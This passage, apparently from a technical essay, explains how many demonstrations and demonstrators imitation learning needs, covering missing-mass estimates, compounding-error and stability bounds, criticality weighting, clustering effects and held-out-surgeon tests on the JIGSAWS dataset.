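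For heavy-tailed distributions, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass becomes accurate in relative terms as the sample grows. Probabilities in these distributions fall slowly along the list, so there are very many rare kinds, and the number seen exactly once keeps growing with the sample. Chance fluctuations in that number, on which the estimate is based, become small relative to the number itself. When probabilities halve at each step, the expected number of kinds seen once stays near 1.4 however large the sample, and about a fifth of datasets contain none. The missing mass is therefore easiest to estimate when a great deal remains unseen, and a warehouse in that position would still face many situations that its demonstrations don't cover.

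The other option is to make stronger assumptions. Mossel and Ohannessian show that if the probabilities are known to fall by a constant factor at each step, estimating that factor from the data is enough. For the warehouse, such an assumption would have to come from another source, such as accident records, because it concerns situations that the recordings don't contain.

### Sorting situations into kinds

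All of this assumes that the engineer's labels are given, but there is no natural way to divide situations into kinds. A person stepping out from the left and a person stepping out from the right could count as one kind or two. A person carrying a ladder might deserve a separate label.

The expected missing mass depends on how finely the engineer divides runs into kinds. If all runs count as one kind, it is zero. With 100 equally common kinds, it is 1.8% after 400 runs. Splitting each kind into two equally likely ones raises it to 13%, a second split raises it to 37%, and a third to 61%, although the warehouse and the recordings have not changed. Berend and Kontorovich prove that repeated splitting drives the expected missing mass towards 100% for any distribution. In the limit no two runs are alike, so every run is a kind seen once and the Good–Turing estimate is also 100%.

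A missing mass therefore means little without the list of labels used to calculate it. For safety, it seems sensible to give separate labels to situations that call for different responses. Some situations that call for the same response also need separate labels. A person in dark clothing calls for the same braking as a person in a bright vest, but the policy may recognise only one of them.

Maurer replaces the list with a distance, r. The missing mass is the probability that a new case lies further than r from every recorded case, and the estimate is the share of recorded cases that lie further than r from all the others. The 39-point guarantee still holds. But somebody has to choose r and the measure of distance, and under a poor measure a person could count as close to a pillar. Maurer also shows that in spaces with very many dimensions, two datasets of the same size can have very different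 missing masses, because a single central case may lie close to everything else. Camera images have many dimensions, though Maurer notes that real data often vary in far fewer ways than their number of dimensions suggests.

*Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) extends the method to the probability that a new case falls near one recorded exactly k times. With k = 1, the managers could estimate how often the vehicle would meet a situation close to one recorded only once. Yi proves that the worst-case error is of the same order as without neighbourhoods, however "near" is defined, provided the definition is fixed in advance. For 400 runs and k = 1, though, the explicit guarantee still allows a typical error of 24 percentage points.

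### Counting moments instead of runs

The Good–Turing estimate fails when applied to the 480,000 recorded moments instead of the 400 runs, because successive moments are dependent. Almost every scene appears several times in a row, so hardly any appears exactly once, and the estimate falls to nearly zero.

In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) show that the Good–Turing estimate can fall far below the true missing mass. They analyse a sequence that stays in its current state with probability 1 − p at each step and otherwise jumps to a state chosen at random. If there are far more states than steps and p is at most a quarter, the true missing mass averages at least 75%, while the Good–Turing estimate averages at most p. A longer sequence doesn't help if the states still far outnumber the steps.

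Their remedy is to leave out a moment's neighbours as well as the moment itself before checking whether its state appears elsewhere. The gap must be longer than the sequence's *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps it takes for the state to stop depending on where the sequence started. The mean squared error is then about the mixing time divided by the number of moments, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the vehicle's surroundings take about one run of 1,200 moments to change completely, 480,000 moments provide about as much information as 400 independent ones, so counting moments has no advantage over counting runs.

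### Unseen situations that resemble seen ones

A policy may handle a situation well without having seen it, so the missing mass (the probability of meeting a situation absent from the demonstrations) is not a failure rate. A vehicle that has learned to brake for people crossing from the right may well brake for someone crossing from the left. Other unseen situations, such as a burst pipe, may need a response that the policy could not infer from the recordings.

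Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, draw a similar distinction between arbitrary facts and facts that follow a rule. A learner can't work out what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday from other people's lunches, but it can learn the rule for which of two numbers is larger. They prove that a language model whose probabilities match real frequencies invents arbitrary facts at a rate of at least roughly the Good–Turing estimate, under some assumptions about how such facts are distributed. This lower bound does not apply to facts that follow a rule.

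Feldman and colleagues make the point exact for a predictor that applies a general rule and memorises every training case the rule gets wrong. On new data, this predictor fails only on cases that were not in the training data and that the rule gets wrong, so its error rate is the missing mass of the region where the rule fails. The estimate of this rate therefore counts only the kinds of case that appeared once in training and that the rule gets wrong. If the general rule handles nine of the 12 warehouse runs whose situation appeared only once, the estimated failure rate from unseen situations falls from 3% to 0.75%.

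This estimate can be wrong because it uses the same data that shaped the rule. Feldman and colleagues show that it can be inaccurate even when the rule's error rate on the training data is close to its error rate on new cases. They prove that it is accurate when the rule comes from a sufficiently restricted class, but the class of large neural networks is probably not restricted enough. An engineer could retrain the policy 12 times, leaving out a different one of the 12 runs each time, and check what it does in the situation that the remaining runs don't cover. This directly tests whether resemblance helps, but 12 cases give only a rough answer, and the method has no general guarantee if leaving out one run can change the policy a lot. Proofs about imitation learning often avoid the question by assuming that the policy gets every unseen state wrong.

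## How imitation error depends on the number of demonstrations

Proofs that treat every unseen state as a failure can still show how fast a policy improves with more demonstrations. They have to account for *compounding error*, the growth of mistakes over a run, which does not arise in ordinary prediction. A policy's actions determine what it observes next, so one mistake can take it to a state the demonstrators never reached, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

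### How mistakes compound

Suppose that a run has H steps, and that on the states demonstrators visit, the policy chooses a different action from theirs with probability e at each step. Suppose also that it never recovers from its first mistake and loses every step from then on. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs the remaining H − t + 1 steps, so the expected loss is

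He + (H − 1)e(1 − e) + (H − 2)e(1 − e)² + … + e(1 − e)ᴴ⁻¹

The sum has H terms, each at most He, so it is at most H²e. For small e it is about half that. Rajaraman and colleagues credit the H²e bound to a 2010 paper by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell.

A two-minute warehouse run has 1,200 steps. If the policy makes a mistake at one step in 10,000, about 11% of runs contain a mistake, and the average loss is 69 steps, or nearly 6% of the run. Doubling the run to four minutes raises the loss to 266 steps, almost four times as much. If the vehicle could get back on course within two seconds of each mistake, a two-minute run would lose only about 2.4 steps on average. But the recordings contain few examples of this, because skilled operators rarely go off course.

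### The worst case

The mistake rate e depends on the number of demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate it for a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. The policy copies that action wherever the recordings show it, so it can only go wrong in a state that no demonstration visited at that step. The probability of being in such a state is a missing mass, and on average it is at most (4/9) · S/N, where S is the number of states and N the number of demonstrations. Putting this in place of e gives

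J(π\*) − E[J(π̂)] ≲ S · H²/N

Here J is the expected total reward of a run, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The demonstrator's policy is π\*, the learned policy is π̂, and E is the average over possible datasets. The sign ≲ means "at most, apart from a constant factor". Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound, but doubling the run length quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to keep the bound the same.

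Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method does better in the worst case. They construct a task with one common state, one dead end, and S − 2 rare states that each come up with probability 1/(N + 1) at every step. The demonstrator's action leads to a fresh draw from the common and rare states. Any other action leads to the dead end, where the run earns nothing more. The right action in a state can change from one step to the next, so seeing the right action at step 5 doesn't show which action is right at step 6.

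At any given step, N demonstrations miss a particular rare state with probability of about 37%. The learner therefore meets an unseen state with probability of order S/N at each step and has to guess. A wrong guess ruins the rest of the run, so the expected error is again of order S · H²/N.

The limit holds even if the learner can ask the demonstrator for the right action during its own runs. If it takes any other action, it lands in the dead end and learns nothing more from that run. It therefore does best by following the demonstrator's answers, which makes its N runs the same as N ordinary demonstrations.

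A learner can do better if it knows the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Rajaraman and colleagues propose MIMIC-MD, an algorithm that splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies every action in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate where the demonstrator goes after leaving the states seen in the first half. It then chooses actions for the unseen states so that its own movements, calculated from the dynamics, match that estimate. This lowers the bound by a factor of √H, to S · H^(3/2)/N. For a 1,200-step run, that factor is about 35.

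Even with known dynamics, the loss can't fall below order S · H/N in the worst case, because a run may start in a state that no demonstration visited and stay there. The warehouse would also need a simulator of how people move, which is much harder to build than one for the vehicle.

### When the length of the run stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a bound that does not contain H at all. With probability 1 − δ, behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the version described at the start, satisfies

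J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ)/N

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and |Π| is the number of candidate policies from which the algorithm chooses. The candidates must include the demonstrator's own policy. For H to disappear completely, R and |Π| must also not grow with the length of the run.

A simple case shows why this works. Suppose that the demonstrator and every candidate always act the same way in the same situation. Until their first disagreement, a candidate and the demonstrator produce identical runs, so the candidate loses reward only in runs that contain a disagreement. If a candidate would disagree somewhere in a share q of runs, it matches all N demonstrations with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. This is the calculation behind the rule of three, except that there are now |Π| candidates to rule out. With 95% confidence, every candidate that matches all the demonstrations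 disagrees in at most a share

(3 + ln|Π|)/N

of runs. For 400 demonstrations and a million candidates, that is 4.2%, whether a run lasts two minutes or two hours.

The bound of Rajaraman and colleagues does contain H², but the two results are consistent. Their policy is a table with a separate entry for each state at each step. With A possible actions there are A^(S·H) such tables, so ln|Π| is S · H · ln A. A reward of up to 1 per step makes R equal to H. Multiplying the two gives S · H²/N again, apart from the factor ln A. If the same table applies at every step, ln|Π| is only S · ln A and one factor of H disappears. Leaving out constants and ln A, the bounds on the loss are:

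| Reward | Same table at every step | Separate table for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most R per run | R · S/N | R · S · H/N |
| At most 1 per step | S · H/N | S · H²/N |

Most neural networks use the same parameters at every step, so the more favourable column is usually the relevant one.

How much it helps to ask the demonstrator for corrections also depends on whether the tables are separate or shared. With separate tables, asking for corrections replaces H² with μH if any single mistake adds at most μ to the total loss once the demonstrator takes over. Foster and colleagues prove that it brings no improvement in general with a shared table, although they construct special cases in which it helps a great deal.

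It is harder to ensure that the candidates include the demonstrator's policy. If even the best candidate makes mistakes at a rate e₀ per step, the bound for ordinary mistake-counting gains a term R · H · e₀, which more demonstrations do not reduce. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) reports that the logarithmic loss has the same weakness in simple examples, and that efficient algorithms can correct it only up to a limit.

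Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design, which guaranteed that the condition held. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the share of reward lost did not grow with the length of the run. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, and they attribute this growth to longer sequences needing a more complex rule. The condition may not hold in the warehouse, where human demonstrators could react to a sound that the vehicle's sensors don't record. No policy that relies on those sensors could reproduce that reaction exactly.

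### Demonstrators who vary their actions

If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, one contrary recording is enough to rule out a candidate policy. The learner needs far more data when the demonstrator's actions vary at random, because it has to estimate how often each action occurs. Foster and colleagues show that the main term of the loss is then of order √(σ² · ln|Π|/N), where the variance σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward. Harmless variation, such as passing a pillar on either side, therefore adds almost nothing to the loss.

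Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare published results by the number of demonstrations needed to reduce the loss to ε. This number is generally of order 1/ε for consistent demonstrators and 1/ε² for varying ones. Reducing the loss from 10% to 1% therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations when the demonstrator is consistent, and a hundred times as many when the demonstrator varies.

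Rajaraman and colleagues obtained a rate close to 1/N even for varying demonstrators, but only for the loss averaged over datasets. In that average, datasets that happen to produce a policy better than the demonstrator offset those that produce a worse one. A warehouse has only one dataset, and Foster and colleagues prove that the faster rate does not hold reliably for a single dataset.

Even if each of the eight operators is perfectly consistent, their combined demonstrations may vary as if they came from one inconsistent operator. If some brake as soon as a person comes near the aisle and others wait until the person steps out, the same observation leads to different recorded actions. Unless the policy's inputs identify the operator, imitation error falls at the slower rate, and the difference between braking early and braking late affects the outcome.

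### Continuous actions and stability

These bounds count an action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between braking and driving on. A steering angle can take any value, so a learned policy almost never reproduces it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give an example in which a learner can estimate a curve from N points to within about 1/N but has a mistake rate of 100% because it never matches the exact value.

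With continuous actions, the loss depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Control engineers call a system *exponentially stable* if the effect of a disturbance after t steps is at most C · ρᵗ times its original size, for constants C and ρ < 1. In such a system, if every action is off by at most ε, the deviation never exceeds C · ε/(1 − ρ). With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, steering errors that each shift the vehicle by a millimetre add up to at most a centimetre. If deviations instead grow by 5% a step, at ten steps a second, a single one-millimetre error becomes 13 centimetres after ten seconds and, in principle, 17 metres after twenty.

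Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation can be unsafe even when the system is stable both on its own and under the demonstrator's control. In the worst case, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy in use exceeds its error on the demonstrator's states by a factor that grows as 1.05ᴴ, up to a fixed ceiling.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. A learner that imitates risks applying corrections meant for the other system. If it knew the dynamics, it could restrict itself to policies that keep the real system stable.

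Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for systems that may be unstable on their own, such as a pole being balanced, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. They also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids this growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator keeps the system stable.

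*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies. In the first, action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out before using a new observation. If the system is stable on its own, long enough chunks limit the policy's error in use to a constant multiple of its training error, however long the run, because deviations have time to die out before the policy can react to them badly. However, a vehicle that ignored its sensors for the length of a chunk would respond late to a person stepping into its path.

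The other remedy also works for unstable systems if the demonstrator can stabilise them. It involves slightly disturbing the demonstrator's actions during some recordings and logging the actions the demonstrator intended. The recordings then show how to recover from small deviations. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can prevent the error from growing exponentially, without questioning the demonstrator again.

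More recent work supports the central role of stability. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, study policies that round each action to one of a fixed set of values, as many robot policies do. They prove that the rounding errors grow at most polynomially with the run length H if the dynamics are stable and the policy is smooth enough. More demonstrations do not remove these errors. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that, in a plasma-control problem, training on the states the learner reaches reduces error growth from exponential to polynomial. So the worst-case finding that querying the demonstrator doesn't help does not apply to every continuous problem.

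Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested stability in twelve simulated robot-arm tasks by disturbing single actions and measuring whether the resulting deviation grew or decayed, usually over the next 24 steps. In most states, the deviation showed no clear growth or decay. Clear growth was more common than clear decay, and letting the policy react at every step rarely turned growth into clear decay.

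The growth was mild, though. In human demonstrations, the median rate was about 0.9% a step for moving a can, which compounds to 24% over 24 steps. The rate was more than twice as high for hanging up a tool, which requires more precision. Goyal also found that most growth comes early, so extending these rates over a whole run would overstate the total growth. The simulated tasks seem to fall between the stability that the favourable theorems assume and the explosive growth of the worst cases.

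### Rare states where mistakes are costly

All these bounds limit an average over runs. As a rough approximation, the expected loss is a sum over states:

loss ≈ Σ d(s) · e(s) · c(s)

where d(s) is how often state s occurs, e(s) is the probability of a mistake there and c(s) is what the mistake costs. If d(s) is tiny, the policy can fail every time in state s and still have a small average loss.

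The warehouse's emergencies occur in 0.5% of runs. With 400 demonstrations and a million candidates, the bound on disagreement with the demonstrator was 4.2% of runs, more than eight times the emergency rate. Lowering the bound to 0.5% would take about 3,360 demonstrations, and even then all the disagreements could occur in emergencies. It would take about 33,600 demonstrations to guarantee that the policy acts as the demonstrator would in nine out of ten emergencies.

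The managers could include accidents in the reward, for example by counting a collision as 1,000 failed deliveries. But this would also make R about 1,000 times as large. The bound would then allow an average loss equivalent to 42 failed deliveries per run, so it would be useless.

Behaviour cloning itself takes no account of c(s), since its loss treats all recorded moments alike. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, try to measure this missing factor. They define the criticality of a state as the harm that the worst small change to the demonstrator's action would do there:

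C(s) = max Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a)

Here a is the demonstrator's action, δ is a change within a fixed limit, and Q is a learned score that is higher when the run is more likely to fail. Q is estimated by keeping the cloned policy fixed and training a second policy to make it fail through small changes to its actions. In a task that involved picking up a hammer, criticality peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle, before it touched anything.

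In a cube-stacking task, the cloned policy's errors tended to be larger in the more critical states. Ciftci and colleagues then retrained the policies with more weight on critical states and tested each one 100 times.

| Task | Equal weights | Weighted by criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 68% | 91% |
| Turning a tap | 39% | 47% |
| Inserting a peg | 26% | 25% |
| Hammering a nail | 61% | 83% |
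| Average | 48.5% | 61.5% |

The gains in stacking and hammering are too large to be due to chance, but the gain in turning a tap could be. Weighting by distance to the object reduced average success to 2%. On a real robot, weighting by criticality raised success from 56% to 76% in one task and to 88% in another, where the baseline was also 56%. Each policy had 25 trials, so the smaller of these gains could easily be due to chance.

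These critical moments are a small part of each run but occur in every run. A person stepping into the path is also rare across runs, which makes criticality much harder to estimate. Ciftci and colleagues trained the disturbing policy for 50 runs in one real-robot task and 150 in the other. In the warehouse, 150 runs would have a 47% chance of containing no emergency, in which case the criticality score for emergency states would be a guess. The method is also designed to find small errors, whereas driving on instead of braking is a large one. Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting can't supply a response that the demonstrations don't contain.

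### Whether worst-case bounds apply to neural networks

One objection to these bounds is that real learners do much better. With 100 states and 400 demonstrations, the table-based bound allows a loss of 160,000 steps in a 1,200-step run. Lowering the bound to 1% of the run would take 5.3 million demonstrations. Yet the hammering policy above learned from 20 demonstrations and succeeded in 61% of its tests. A network gives similar outputs for similar states, so the demonstrations don't have to include every state.

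Counting candidate policies is also unrealistic. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has a ln|Π| of about 22 million, which makes the horizon-free bound meaningless at 400 demonstrations. Foster and colleagues extend their result to infinite sets of policies by using finer measures of complexity, but a warehouse operator would struggle to calculate these for a large network. The bounds are therefore almost useless for predicting how many demonstrations a network needs.

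But some of the limits don't depend on treating states as unrelated. Simchowitz and colleagues show that error can grow exponentially even when the demonstrators, dynamics and policies are all smooth. Foster and colleagues prove that a loss of order H/N is unavoidable in a task with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. This holds even when the learner knows the dynamics, can ask the demonstrator questions and can recover from mistakes.

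Rare events create a similar ambiguity. Two operators might drive identically until a person steps out, when one brakes and the other steers around the person. A dataset without emergencies would be the same from either operator, so no learning algorithm could use it to determine which response to copy. A network may still respond well because the situation resembles something in its training data. The experiments on the length of runs don't show how often that happens, because they measured average reward, which hardly changes if a policy fails only in rare events.

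## Why the number of demonstrators matters as well as the number of demonstrations

The error bounds above rely on the N demonstrations being independent draws from one source, but the warehouse's 400 demonstrations come from 8 people, each with different habits. The more these operators differ from one another, the less their demonstrations can show about operators in general.

### How many independent runs 400 clustered runs are worth

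Consider something that the vehicle logs in every run, such as its average speed in corners. This speed varies between operators because of their habits, and between runs by the same operator because of loads and traffic. If σ_b² is the variance between operators and σ_w² is the variance among one operator's runs, the *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that lies between operators:

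r = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

At r = 0, the operators are interchangeable and their runs can be treated as independent. At r = 1, each operator drives the same way every time, so 50 runs from one operator contain no more information than a single run.

Suppose that k operators drive m runs each, and an engineer uses the average over all runs to estimate the cornering speed of operators in general. The variance of this estimate is

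σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

Adding runs by the same operators shrinks only the second term. Dividing the whole expression by the variance that km independent runs would give leaves

1 + (m − 1)r

This is the *design effect*, and the number of runs divided by it is the *effective sample size*. Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026), in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, credit both concepts to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

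If r is 0.1, the warehouse's design effect is 5.9, and its 400 runs give about as much information as 68 independent runs. The margin of error is then 2.4 times as wide as it would be with 400 independent runs.

| Operators | Runs each | Total runs | Effective sample size (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 68 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 79 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 286 |
| 80 | 50 | 4,000 | 678 |

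Another 3,600 runs by the same eight people would add the equivalent of 11 independent runs. However many runs they drive, the effective sample size can't exceed 8/r, which is 80.

The value 0.1 is invented, and the real one depends on what the engineer measures. How often somebody blocks an aisle has little to do with who is driving, so r should be near zero, but the side on which a driver passes a pillar may depend almost entirely on the driver. Eight operators are too few to estimate r precisely. If the estimate were 0.1, the usual 95% interval, which assumes normally distributed speeds, would run from about 0.04 to 0.34. The effective sample size could then be from about 150 down to 22.

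Clustering matters less for emergencies, because there are so few of them. When a dataset contains two emergencies, they happen to different operators seven times out of eight. Even if half of the variation in braking distance is due to the operator, the two are equivalent to about 1.9 independent emergencies on average. On the same assumption, 4,000 runs by the same eight operators would include about 20 emergencies, equivalent to about 9 independent ones. If 80 operators did the 4,000 runs, there would still be about 20 emergencies, but they would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones. So for rare events, more runs by the same people help at first, because the number of emergencies limits the dataset before the number of operators does.

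The design effect applies to estimating an average, so it is only a guide to learning. Fifty runs by one operator pass through different traffic, and a network can learn from that variety even if the driving style never changes. A policy also doesn't need to represent operators in general to drive well. One careful operator may be a better teacher than eight mediocre ones, and as the previous section explained, operators who disagree can slow learning. Only experiments that vary the number of demonstrators can show the net effect.

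### Habits that none of the eight operators has

The bound for events that never occurred also applies when counting demonstrators instead of demonstrations. Suppose none of the eight operators sounds the horn before a blind corner. If the warehouse chose them at random, the 95% upper bound on the share of all operators who sound it is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 operators, none of whom sounded the horn.

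This formula leaves out the number of runs because it assumes that anyone with the habit will show it within 50 runs. If people with the habit show it in only one run in 100, each has about a 40% chance of showing it within 50 runs, and the bound rises to 79%.

Some habits, such as braking late, show only when a person steps out. For such a habit, the bound cannot rule out even that every operator has it. An operator has a 22% chance of meeting any emergency in 50 runs, and 13% of datasets would contain no emergency, so they could not show late braking even if every operator did it.

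Demonstrators are almost never a random sample. Managers hire the operators, and only those who agree to be recorded drive for the recordings. In surgery, Yanik, Intes and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Neural Networks for the Assessment of Surgical Skills* that participation is voluntary and that experts struggle to find time for it because of their clinical duties.

Demonstrators may also have learned from the same person. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (van Amsterdam, Clarkson and Stoyanov, 2021) notes that novice surgeons pick up the differing styles of the experts they imitate. If one instructor trained all eight warehouse operators, the dataset contains only one independent example of any habit that comes from the instruction.

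The framework of Filatrella and colleagues can describe this case, because it allows data to come from several nested levels, such as instructors, operators and runs. In their simplest example, where the learner only estimates an average, the variance of the result is

Σ σ_l²/N_l

Here σ_l² is the variance that level l adds and N_l is the number of units at that level. With one instructor, the instructor's term stays at its full size no matter how many operators and runs the warehouse adds.

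The objection is correct, but it further weakens the managers' claim. The 31% upper limit assumes ideal sampling of the eight people, and if the choice of people was biased, a larger share of operators could have the unseen habit. The managers can respond by narrowing the claim to operators recruited and trained like these eight, which may be enough for a vehicle that will only work in this building.

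### Error bounds that count people

The same reasoning extends from a single habit to a learned policy. Say that a policy suits an operator if it agrees closely enough with what that operator does. Suppose that the algorithm chooses among |Π| candidate policies and finds one that suits all k recorded operators. The argument used earlier for demonstrations then shows, with 95% confidence, that the chosen policy fails to suit at most a share

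(3 + ln|Π|)/k

of all operators. For a million candidates and 8 operators this comes to 210%, so it rules nothing out. Lowering it to 10% takes about 168 operators, even with unlimited runs from each of them.

Machine-learning theorists call each source of data a domain, so each operator here is a domain. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies the share of domains where a learned rule's error exceeds a chosen threshold. It uses the term *domain sample complexity* for the number of observed domains needed to generalise to new ones.

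In practice each operator also supplies a limited number of runs. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) proves a guarantee for this case that requires a minimum number of domains and a minimum number of samples from each. If both minimums are met, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of domains. The proof assigns half of the total failure probability, δ, to the risk that the m observed domains are unrepresentative. It divides the other half equally among the domains, giving each δ/(2m) for the risk that its samples misrepresent it.

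Under this guarantee, extra runs therefore can't make up for too few operators. Adding operators slightly increases the number of runs needed from each one, because each operator's share of δ shrinks.

Related results also depend on both numbers. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) gives a bound with an additional term for model complexity, and concludes that the risk of overfitting is higher when a model must handle new domains. A bound in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) becomes tight as the number of domains and the number of samples per domain grow without limit. Like the earlier worst-case bounds, these are probably too pessimistic to predict how many operators a warehouse needs demonstrations from, since real operators have much in common.

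### Testing on people left out of training

An engineer can also measure directly how well a model generalises to a new person. In a *held-out run test*, the engineer keeps back a few runs by every operator and trains on the rest, so the training data include every operator in the test. In a *held-out demonstrator test*, the engineer trains on seven operators' runs and tests on the eighth's, then repeats this with each operator held out in turn. For a policy, the held-out demonstrator test measures how closely its actions match a new operator's, but test runs are needed to find out whether the vehicle would complete its deliveries.

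Researchers have often compared the two tests on JIGSAWS (the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set), a public dataset of video and instrument movements from the da Vinci surgical robot. Eight surgeons each performed three exercises on a bench-top model up to five times, giving 39 trials of suturing, 36 of knot tying and 28 of needle passing. Two were experts who reported over 100 hours of robotic surgery, two had between 10 and 100 hours, and four were novices.

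The models in these studies use a recording to either classify the gesture or rate the surgeon's skill. They are only indirect evidence about imitation because they do not learn to operate, but they can show how strongly a model's accuracy depends on whether its training data included the same surgeon.

Fard, Ameri and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Learning Approach for Skill Evaluation in Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, trained two standard classifiers to tell experts from novices by their suturing movements. They report that accuracy "decreases 16%" on surgeons who were not in the training data. That figure is relative, since the best accuracy fell about 14 percentage points, from 85.7% on new trials by known surgeons to about 72% on new surgeons.

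The 16% figure is weak evidence for the size of the effect because it compares two different classifiers and the underlying results look unreliable. Logistic regression, the better classifier for known surgeons, fell from 85.7% accuracy on them to 70.5% on unfamiliar surgeons, while a support vector machine rose from 58.7% to 72.1%. There is no good reason why unfamiliar surgeons should be easier to classify, so the rise suggests that results from 39 trials are unstable. The results table also gives logistic regression a higher overall accuracy on known surgeons (85.7%) than its accuracy on either experts (83.5%) or novices (79.3%), which is impossible if the figures are shares of correct answers.

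### Recognising the surgeon instead of the skill

A more recent experiment shows that testing on held-out runs can overstate how well a model handles new demonstrators. In *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment*, Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) built twelve versions of a model that classifies surgeons as novice, intermediate or expert from video. All twelve scored 100% in all three exercises on new trials by surgeons already in the training data, but they scored between 75.0% and 97.3% on new surgeons.

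Rezaei and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to how JIGSAWS labels skill. Each surgeon has a single skill level that applies to all of their trials. A model can therefore identify the surgeon from tempo or instrument handling and output that surgeon's label from the training data, without learning anything about skill. Testing on a surgeon who was not in the training data removes this shortcut.

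The scores on new surgeons also need some caution. In each exercise, nine of the twelve versions scored exactly 75% or 87.5% (six or seven eighths). This would happen if a version got every trial by one or two surgeons wrong and all the others right. If so, the test has about eight independent results, and seven correct out of eight has a 95% interval from 47% to 99.7%. By the same calculation as for unseen habits, a model that classified all eight surgeons correctly could still fail on 31% of new ones.

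The best version averaged 96.9% over the three exercises. Rezaei and colleagues chose it using the same results they report, and they acknowledge that this makes the figure an upper estimate.

Gesture recognition is a useful comparison because it largely avoids this shortcut. The model has to label each moment of a trial with a gesture, such as pushing the needle through the tissue, and every surgeon performs many gestures. The review by van Amsterdam and colleagues gives results from both tests for nine models on the suturing trials. All nine were less accurate on new surgeons, by 3.4 to 14.2 percentage points. Personal style therefore seems to matter even when identifying the surgeon doesn't reveal the correct label.

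Behaviour cloning is closer to gesture recognition than to skill classification, because the right action changes from moment to moment. But a policy could still use a version of the shortcut. If its inputs include the vehicle's recent speed, it may identify the operator from them and predict that person's braking habits, which would help it do well on held-out runs by the same eight operators. Once deployed, the policy itself controls the speed, so there is no operator to identify.

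### Which model looks best

The choice of test also affects which model an engineer would select. In *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery*, Hu, Ranne and colleagues (2026) trained seven neural networks to predict the scores that a surgeon had given each suturing trial for qualities such as respect for tissue. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted scores put the trials in the same order as the surgeon's scores and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance.

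| Network | New trials, known surgeons | New surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Video, without memory of earlier frames | 0.898 | 0.568 |
| Video, with memory of earlier frames | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Instrument movements only (transformer) | 0.560 | −0.013 |

The network that ranked first on known surgeons ranked sixth of seven on new ones. An engineer who relied on the held-out run test would have chosen it over a network whose performance hardly dropped when the surgeon changed. With only eight surgeons, the ranking on new people is also uncertain, but a fall from 0.560 to about zero is hard to dismiss.

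The gesture results show a similar pattern. The nine models' scores were close on known surgeons (82.0% to 86.3%) but lower and more spread out on new surgeons (67.8% to 81.7%). The most accurate model on known surgeons was not the most accurate on new ones.

### Whether eight people are enough for the test

Funke, Mees and colleagues (2019), in *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks*, argue that JIGSAWS is too small for a meaningful test on new surgeons. Their network reached 95% to 100% accuracy on new trials by surgeons it had already seen in training. But when one of the two experts is excluded from training, the network has only one expert left to learn from. In a test on knot tying, it classified most novices correctly but struggled with the experts and intermediates.

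Holding out one demonstrator for testing can understate how well the finished network would perform. With two experts, the test measures what a network learns from one, while the finished network would learn from both. The problem is milder in the warehouse, where each round would still train on seven of the eight operators.

However, if two experts are too few to test a claim about experts in general, they are also too few to support it, so a shortage of experts does not justify relying on the held-out run test instead. Studies of skill assessment nevertheless tended to use the easier test. Yanik and colleagues reviewed 25 such papers published up to mid-2020 and found nine that tested on new trials by known surgeons, and none that relied only on tests with new surgeons. In gesture recognition, by contrast, van Amsterdam and colleagues describe the test on new surgeons as the gold standard,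 and most of the recent work they reviewed uses only that test.

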